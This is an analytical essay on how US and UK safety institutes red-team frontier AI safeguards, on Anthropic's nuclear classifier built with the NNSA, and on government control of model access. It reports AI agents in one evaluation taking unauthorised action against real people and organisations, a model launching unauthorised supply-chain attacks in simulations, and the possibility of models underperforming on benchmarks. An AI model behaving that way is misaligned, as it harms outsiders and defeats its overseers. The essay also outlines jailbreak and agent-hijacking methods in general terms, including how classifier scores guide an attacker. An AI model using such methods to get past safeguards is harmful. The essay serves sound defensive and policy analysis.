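| Early safeguards | Non-public prototypes | Early versions of its classifiers | Finding weaknesses before release |
| Less protected models | "Helpful-only" versions with some guardrails removed | A range from wholly unprotected to fully protected | Measuring what the model can do, and building an attack in stages |
| Internal documents | Policy guidance on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities, reports and detailed content rules | Choosing targets and knowing what counts as a failure |
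| A view inside the safeguards | The written reasoning of its safety monitors | Classifier scores during testing | Seeing why an attempt failed and how nearly it worked |
| Relaxed enforcement | Selected protections and account bans switched off | Not described | Testing one layer at a time without losing access |

A helpful-only model will attempt almost any request. It gives testers a baseline for judging jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets past a refusal may still produce a poor answer. If the helpful-only model can't help with a dangerous task either, the jailbreak matters much less.

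The classifier scores save testers a great deal of time because they show how close a blocked request came to getting through, while an outsider learns only that it was blocked. If one version of a request scored 0.95 for suspicion and another 0.80 (invented figures), a tester would know that the second came closer. The scores would help an attacker in the same way, so a developer would be very reluctant to let them leak.

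CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the companies also shared training data, but neither company mentions sharing it.

The institutes send back reports of vulnerabilities, along with attacks that the developer can replay against the next version of its model. They also give advice, which would not appear in a count of jailbreaks. Anthropic credits both institutes with questioning its assumptions about what evidence its threat models needed, how it should monitor a model after release and how quickly it could respond to trouble.

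### Two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user, for instance by browsing websites where the user has logged in. In July 2025, OpenAI and CAISI tried a new kind of collaboration on it. CAISI's team, which combined specialists in conventional cybersecurity and in AI agents, used early access to learn how the system fitted together, then attacked the released version.

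CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in the product's software. According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the design. CyberScoop attributes this mistake to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account is the more direct source. The team later found that it could get round those protections by combining the software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could then have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

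The whole sequence worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts that figure is based on or whether an attacker could have tried repeatedly on the same user. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would have succeeded about 88% of the time. CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

That is an impressively short repair time, but it is counted from the report, and the weaknesses were already in a released product before CAISI noticed them. The attack sequence also required several failures at once, so OpenAI may have been able to stop it by repairing the software without making the model much harder to hijack. OpenAI has not said which part it changed. Developers cannot generally expect to fix a jailbreak this quickly, especially if they have to retrain a classifier.

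A channel that passes on only serious findings would have excluded both software flaws on CAISI's first assessment. Their severity became clear only when people with different expertise considered them alongside a weakness in the model, so a severity score given on the first day would have been wrong. A company that received the two bug reports without the later analysis might reasonably have given them low priority.

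### Four months on OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI took longer and was more like joint engineering. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers, including some biosecurity specialists, looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. They examined everything from individual answers to the complete product.

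UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI also built special configurations so the testers could follow up on particular results.

UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports to OpenAI. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of classifiers. OpenAI used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring system and measure the improvement. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it revealed configuration errors that a test of the model alone would have missed. These errors let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering any moderation system.

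OpenAI does not say how often UK AISI's attacks succeeded before and after the changes, how long each repair took or how many reports led to no change. It does report that UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, an attack that evaded the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the testers were developing it. OpenAI would therefore probably have noticed a real attacker doing the same work and eventually banned the account.

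This is encouraging, but the defence then depends on detecting attackers as well as blocking requests. An attacker with many accounts would be harder to catch, and someone who obtained a finished jailbreak could skip the easily noticed process of developing it. The second possibility is a good reason to keep working attacks confidential even after the developer has improved its safeguards.

OpenAI also notes that the testers had tools and information no real attacker would have, so some failures would have been much harder to find from outside. That caveat is fair for any test of this kind. But this access also made the tests productive, since a public contest would have been very unlikely to give participants the monitor's private reasoning.

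### Anthropic's classifiers

Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. They evaluated several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment and continued to find weaknesses afterwards. The teams were in contact every day at critical stages.

Some of the weaknesses allowed misleading text to make a classifier treat harmful material as acceptable. Anthropic says it has patched these. The testers also disguised harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them, which led Anthropic to improve its detection and filtering. In addition, the testers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its safeguards when it published its account.

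One universal jailbreak had a larger effect. Anthropic decided that blocking that attack alone would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured the safeguards against the whole class. This is probably the best evidence in either company's account that the government testers changed something important, because a company wouldn't redesign a major defence just to please a partner.

However, Anthropic gives no success rates or repair times and does not say which institute found what. Its account also does not show how much the redesign helped. The institutes have added little. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of safeguards, then refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does much the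 same. Almost all of the public record of these tests therefore comes from the developers whose products were tested.

### Whether a finding reaches other developers

If UK AISI found a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards that Google's models shared, OpenAI would hear about it promptly. The simplest way for Google to benefit would be for the same testers to try the attack on Google's model under Google's own agreement. They could then tell Google that its model had failed without mentioning OpenAI.

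The institutes may well use findings from one developer's system when testing another's. They tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in the same period, and a red-teamer who has just broken one system is unlikely to forget how when testing the next. Both institutes also hold every attack from the 2026 red-teaming competition. But neither has described a procedure for passing findings between developers, and their agreements may restrict it. Sharing an attack designed with the help of confidential documents could reveal their contents.

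Such attacks may also be less useful against other developers' systems. Anthropic says some of the successful methods were tailored to its defences, and the attacks that transferred so well in the competitions came from people without inside knowledge. The more a tester knows about one developer's safeguards, the more the resulting attack will probably depend on the details of those safeguards, though several companies could still share the same general type of weakness.

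An institute solves part of the incentive problem for a leading developer. In the earlier invented example, the company with the strongest model gave up 2 to receive findings worth only 1 from a weaker rival. Suppose instead that an institute's expert testing is worth 4 to that company and takes staff time worth 2. The company gains 2, whatever its rivals do. If the institute passes the finding to the rival, the rival gains 5 and the company loses some of its advantage. The company would still be better off taking part as long as that loss was less than 2. A developer that expected a larger loss would insist on confidentiality or decline to take part.

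OpenAI emphasises a slower route, in which governments use their experience to develop best practices for the whole industry. Much of what testers learn can be lost this way, as a recent example shows. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the document treats an agent hijacked by prompt injection as following instructions, even though they come from an attacker. The attack on ChatGPT Agent would therefore fall outside the document's central definition. Its advice on containing agents might still limit the damage from such an attack, but other developers would not learn from it that seemingly harmless software flaws can become dangerous when combined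 with hijacking.

The companies' own accounts, such as OpenAI's post, are the clearest documented route by which the lessons of 2025 reached other developers. They describe types of weakness but leave out the material needed to test for them. OpenAI and Anthropic could have sent that material to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, but neither has said that it passed on the institutes' jailbreaks. Anthropic did promise, in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, to share its approach to a separate nuclear classifier with the Forum.

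### What the institutes publish

Until December 2025, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. That month it published a summary of two years of testing in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and that the level of protection varied between companies.

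UK AISI published much more about individual models in 2026. It reported on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from beginning to end. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the GPT-5.5 evaluation also covered safeguards. On 28 September, UK AISI published a finding unfavourable to OpenAI, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's previous models had.

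It has also published some findings about methods. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in July it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Publishing such lessons is close to the ideal compromise for confidential testing, because developers that were not involved can learn what tends to go wrong without seeing another company's monitor.

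In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It published a technical report and, in October, an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. IT Brief UK reports that the tested configurations were not commercially available and that the institute was restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring. Developers that lend specially configured models to a government tester have to consider the risk that the models will act against outsiders during testing, as well as the risk of leaks.

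In the 2025 cases, OpenAI published how severe CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was and how long the repair took, but not the working attack. UK AISI's dozen or more reports on the biological safeguards also remained private, as did the documents and classifier scores that Anthropic supplied. Most of this should stay private, but the two companies could release the missing repair times and the number of unresolved reports with little risk, just as the Forum could release its own totals.

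CAISI has published less, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Its earlier publications include an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In July 2026 it and UK AISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. An institute can test an open-weight model without asking the developer for access, and has no confidential relationship to protect when it writes up the results. The public may therefore learn more about open models than about the most capable closed ones.

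### Classified tests and foreign partners

CAISI can also call on the rest of the US government through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it established in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They brought in the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

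The taskforce covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. The May 2026 agreements allow evaluators from across government to take part in testing a developer's model, and allow work in classified environments.

Classified testing lets people who know military secrets judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. A government weapons specialist can tell whether an answer is right, while a company's biologists or engineers may only be able to tell that it sounds plausible. But when CAISI reports the result, confirming to the company exactly which sentence was correct may itself reveal a secret. The developer may have to work from a general warning or a score, or get security clearances for some of its staff so they can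 receive more. NIST has not explained how it handles this.

The taskforce also means that more agencies may learn about a weakness. The NSA, for example, gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting government systems, so it could have uses for an unrepaired flaw that a standards agency would not. There is no public evidence that any TRAINS member has used a developer's findings to gather intelligence. A developer would still want the agreement to specify which agencies receive a report and for what purpose.

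Sharing between countries raises the same concern. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to carry out joint testing and to share research, model access and staff. Later that year, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the 2025 work on both companies' safeguards drew on the same partnership. Cooperation between these two institutes therefore clearly includes confidential material about particular models.

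It is less clear how much of what developers share with these testers reaches anyone else. In May 2026, UK AISI signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart on evaluation practices and research findings, and in June the British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI safety. An international network of similar bodies met in Seoul in July to work on evaluation methods. These arrangements can spread better testing methods without the participants sharing any working jailbreaks.

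Britain's renewed partnership with Canada might go further. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, provides for sharing more information about frontier AI risks and for exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The fuller text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* mentions "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Their channels could carry a specific finding securely, but the governments have not said whether developers would have to agree first.

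### Who controls access

Developers have considerable power over this testing because they decide when to provide a model and how much help to give with it. An institute that publishes something embarrassing, or passes a finding to a competitor against the developer's wishes, could have more trouble getting the next model. This gives institutes a reason to be cautious even if no developer threatens them.

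UK AISI's access came into doubt in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Earlier in the year, the White House had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. UK AISI's access therefore depended on the US government as well as on the companies, and a voluntary agreement with a developer did not protect it from US intervention.

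On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that his government had secured access to the latest models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by Washington. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under evaluation but did not give a complete list. When a reporter asked how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

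The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the developers or by outside assessors they select. "Entirely" seems too strong, given that UK AISI has published unfavourable results about named models and CAISI found a serious flaw that OpenAI had missed. But the institutes could do much of this work only because the companies gave them access. The agreements have worked well for improving the products of developers that want help, but would be a poor way to examine an unwilling developer.

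A law guaranteeing testers access to models would deal with developers' refusals, but it might not reproduce the cooperation that made the 2025 tests so productive. It could require a company to submit a model by a certain date more easily than it could require engineers to hold weekly meetings, build custom test configurations and explain where they think their defences are weakest. Engineers may also be less candid if they expect a penalty for each flaw testers find. A government could try to combine compulsory access with confidentiality for findings the developer fixes promptly, but it would then need to publish enough about repair times for outsiders to check that the arrangement was working.

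Developers also need the institutes to be dependable. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it values the testing. But the centre's director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. La Nación also reports, citing two former officials, that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

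Critics of that arrangement fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while its defenders think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and funding. A developer may be willing to give an unprotected model and a list of known weaknesses to technical staff it has worked with for two years, but much less willing if it can't tell who in the White House will read their reports.

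## Building a nuclear safeguard when neither side can share its data

A developer and a government that can't show each other their most sensitive material may still be able to exchange something derived from it. Anthropic did this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The classifier is a safeguard in the AI sense of the word. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines the older sense, from nuclear policy, as deterring the spread of weapons by detecting misuse of material or technology early.

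### Two sets of secrets

The classifier grew out of red-teaming. From April 2024, NNSA staff tested whether people could misuse Claude to develop nuclear weapons, first with Claude 3 Sonnet and then with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders don't know whether Claude ever told the testers anything dangerous.

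A company working alone would lack the government's weapons specialists and would face a legal obstacle. On a common reading of the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A company that wrote its own realistic examples of dangerous answers might face the same restrictions.

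Anthropic's constraint was its duty to protect user data. Real conversations would have been the best test material, because nobody can guess everything people ask about nuclear technology. But users would have good reason to object if a company gave their chats to a weapons agency, especially since nearly all of those chats would be innocent.

Security clearances would not have solved the problem, because cleared engineers might still have been unable to use what they knew in a product running on ordinary servers. The NNSA could have trained a classifier on secret examples, but models can retain parts of their training data, so the government might then have had to keep the classifier secret too. insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) describes how three NNSA laboratories built a prototype language model by exchanging only its weights (the parameters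 it learns) while each kept its own data. That arrangement is sensible between weapons laboratories but would be riskier with a private company, because the weights could reveal secret training data.

### From indicators to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with the company's team. The list remains unpublished. Presumably an indicator can describe what a worrying question is about without giving the answer.

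Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a real-time classifier. To test it, they took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300. These synthetic prompts replaced real conversations, so the NNSA could examine every one without seeing anything a user had written.

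Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

It is unclear how separate the training and test material were. Anthropic describes using the synthetic prompts for testing, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company also used them for training. If both sets came from the same few examples, a good score might show only that the classifier recognised familiar material. Repeatedly adjusting the classifier against one test set can also inflate its score.

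### What the test can show

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

Anthropic did not give the mix of prompts, but it can be calculated from these three figures. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, and these misses made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. About 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2) must therefore have been concerning. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

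Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. The test also differed from real use, because nearly three quarters of its prompts were concerning and hardly any real conversations are.

Suppose a classifier checks 10 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous (both numbers are invented). At the detection rate from Anthropic's test, it would catch about 95 of the 100. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at three possible false-positive rates.

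| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are really dangerous |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

Even a classifier that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless conversations would therefore produce more than a hundred false alarms for each real one. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single error.

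The first row is probably too pessimistic for Claude's traffic as a whole. The harmless test prompts seem to have been about nuclear subjects, whereas most users ask for help with tasks like coding or writing a letter, which a nuclear classifier should almost never flag. The people wrongly flagged will mainly be students, engineers, doctors and journalists with a legitimate interest in the subject. How much that matters depends on what follows a flag. Blocking an answer inconveniences the user immediately, while sending the conversation for review takes staff time and reduces the user's privacy somewhat.

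### Trial on real traffic

Anthropic added the classifier to its safeguards as an experiment, monitoring only a percentage of Claude traffic. The classifier had produced no false positives in the test, but it soon produced some in deployment. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

Anthropic caught these errors through a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The additional context showed that people were discussing current events. In the invented example, suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1% and a second step clears 99% of the false alarms while keeping 95% of the real ones. About 100 false alarms and 90 dangerous conversations remain, so nearly half of the flags are real, but the system now misses ten dangerous conversations instead of five.

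The classifier also caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were doing routine tests and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than another prepared test, but the red-teamers weren't trying to evade a classifier they didn't know about. When CAISI and UK AISI deliberately attacked Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, they found several ways past them. Anthropic reports no comparable attack on the nuclear classifier. It says the classifier performed well on real conversations, but gives no detection or false-positive rate for them.

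Deployment also brought back the original constraint that neither side could share its data. The NNSA could check every synthetic prompt, but Anthropic decided which flagged conversations were benign. That is easy when someone is asking about the news, but much harder when a technical question could come from either a reactor engineer or a weapons programme. In those harder cases, the company would want the government's knowledge. Anthropic could write a synthetic version of each one, with the user's details removed, and ask the NNSA to label it.

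### The offer to other developers

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that it could serve as a blueprint for other developers that wanted to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

That depends on what Anthropic shares. If other developers received the working classifier, they could test it on their own traffic and adjust it fairly quickly. If the NNSA allowed Anthropic to share the list of indicators, they could build their own classifier. With only a description of the method, they would need the NNSA's help with most of the work. Anthropic promises an "approach" in its announcement but writes of making "these resources available" in its longer technical account, so any of the three is possible.

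There is no public evidence that another developer has adopted the classifier or built one from the same indicators. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page links to the Axios story about the project but reports no adoption. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (30 January 2026) still describes uncertainty about which safeguards developers should use, and mentions keyword-flagging classifiers only as one possible measure.

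This silence doesn't prove that nothing happened. The Forum publishes nuclear-related information only after careful expert review, and its January update covers theft and sabotage at nuclear facilities, not weapon design. A member could also have installed the classifier without telling anyone. But a second company could safely confirm using it, so the lack of any announcement after more than a year is at least mildly discouraging.

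Anthropic had less reason than usual to keep this safeguard to itself, because few customers choose an AI model for its nuclear classifier and the NNSA had contributed the input that was hardest to obtain.

The blueprint also depends on good relations with the government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over the limits the company placed on military use. An NNSA spokesperson quoted in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. Anthropic could presumably keep running its existing classifier, but updating the indicators for more capable models would be harder if NNSA staff could no longer test Claude.

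### Whether the design suits biology and cybersecurity

Sharing indicators or a finished classifier is safer than sharing working attacks, because the recipient can recognise dangerous content without receiving a prompt that produces it. But the recipient learns less about its own model's weaknesses, because it can't run a list of worrying subjects against the model as it could a rival's jailbreaks. A shared classifier could also leak to attackers.

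The design works best when one party has knowledge the other lacks and can turn that knowledge into warning signs that reveal little about it. It also helps if few innocent people behave like the dangerous ones. Nuclear weapons come close to meeting these conditions, since few people outside governments have a legitimate reason to develop them.

Biology is harder because far more people have legitimate reasons to send dual-use prompts. A good list of indicators might identify the dangerous subject correctly and still flag many legitimate researchers. Developers can reduce these false alarms by checking who is asking. For models under its stricter safety standard, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers, stronger offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks, and exemptions for some users. Indicators from government biologists could improve such a system, but it would still need the exemptions.

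There is a clear need for safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking attempts to misuse its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

In cybersecurity, whether a request is harmful often depends on whether the network's owner has given permission, which a list of dangerous subjects cannot establish. A professional tester and a criminal may ask for the same help with breaking into a network. Indicators also go out of date as software changes, and a government that knows of an unpatched flaw may be unable to describe the warning signs without revealing it. The design seems more promising for recognising known groups of attackers by their behaviour than for classifying individual requests.

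A classifier works only where a developer chooses to run it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the two as the same underlying model, with classifiers added to Fable. Because a classifier is separate from the model, one company can in principle share a classifier with another, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without a classifier.

### Is it needed, and can anyone check it?

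The strongest reason to doubt the need for the classifier is that nuclear weapons require material that is very hard to get. Phillips had a design in 1976 but no plutonium. Experts made a similar point to the Frontier Model Forum at workshops in 2025, and the Forum concluded that it might make more sense to focus on protecting facilities and materials than on the knowledge in AI models. The models may also lack the information needed to be dangerous. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories, who leads the three laboratories' joint model, told insideHPC that commercial models often fall short on questions relevant to the NNSA's mission because they lack its specialised data.

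These points weaken the case but don't defeat it. A government that already had material could still benefit from design help. Rajamanickam was talking about usefulness to weapons laboratories, which is a high standard, and he was describing the models of 2025. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, also included radiological risks in her case for testing, not all of which require weapons-grade material. A classifier that produces few false alarms has fairly minor drawbacks, and it might be worth having even while models give poor answers, because an attempt to get help is itself a warning sign.

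The doubts about verification are harder to answer because outsiders can't examine the indicators, the prompts or the errors, and the agency that checked the results had helped design the system. Publishing the indicators would help people avoid detection. The NNSA also had to leave out anything too secret to share, so the classifier may be weakest on the subjects the government considers most sensitive.

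Government specialists who had no part in the project could write a second test set, run it in a classified environment and publish only the scores. They could include secret subjects and tell Anthropic how many prompts the classifier had missed without explaining which facts made those prompts dangerous. Anthropic could publish the number of harmless test prompts, the number of real conversations flagged and the share of those that reviewers cleared. The last two figures would give outsiders some idea of how often the classifier wrongly flagged real users, which no synthetic test can establish.

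## What governments may do with what they learn

In June 2026, ten months after Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier, an order from another part of the US government, the Commerce Department, forced the company to take its two best models offline. Officials had just learned of a jailbreak. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a developer that shows CAISI a weakness is showing it to a department that can restrict the product.

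### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review with developers.

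Under this review, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

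The order calls for confidentiality and for limits on use and disclosure, but it leaves the details to the framework. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so if an agency misused a developer's findings, the developer would need a contract or another law to sue under.

The section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them.

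A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration then kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the framework leaves out open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state of the art". Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) said outsiders didn't know who had access to it.

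There may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, since a developer could train a model to underperform on it. The need for secrecy is less clear for the rules on handling developers' information. A company deciding whether to hand over a list of known jailbreaks needs to know which agencies may read it and what they may do with it.

### Whether Britain can still test American models

It is also unclear whether the framework limits sharing with foreign governments. Axios could not determine in August whether any would qualify as trusted partners (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and Conner still treated the question as open in October.

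The order doesn't mention foreign governments. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, it would presumably get a model after the American review. A developer that finished a model 40 days before launch and gave the US government the full 30 days would leave UK AISI ten. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took four months. If UK AISI doesn't qualify, it might have to wait for the public release and would lose the chance to get weaknesses fixed beforehand. The framework may also not address foreign governments, which would leave the choice to developers that have good reason not to annoy the White House.

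Events in the autumn fit more than one of these readings. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI but gave comparable American organisations access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Only a week earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a British government spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. So there was probably no uniform ban at the time. The access that Britain announced in October also shows that sharing is possible, but not whether the framework permits it or Washington made an exception.

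Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a more practical point against excluding them, that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a foreign institute that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern them from abroad.

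### Eighteen days in June

The export controls on Anthropic applied to Claude Fable 5, which it sold to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which it gave to selected partners for defensive work. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), a reconstruction that relies largely on unnamed sources.

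| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff for Mythos 5 only |
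| 30 June | The department ends the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models because of a national security threat, but gave no further details. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw them. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

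The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including allies' citizens, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some of those employees presumably worked on the safeguards that officials wanted repaired. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it cut off everyone.

The department cited two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either applies. Fable's users send prompts and get answers but never receive the model itself. The department had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export,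 and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. These doubts didn't help Anthropic when the letter arrived, because it threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it needs a licence. This letter became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to.

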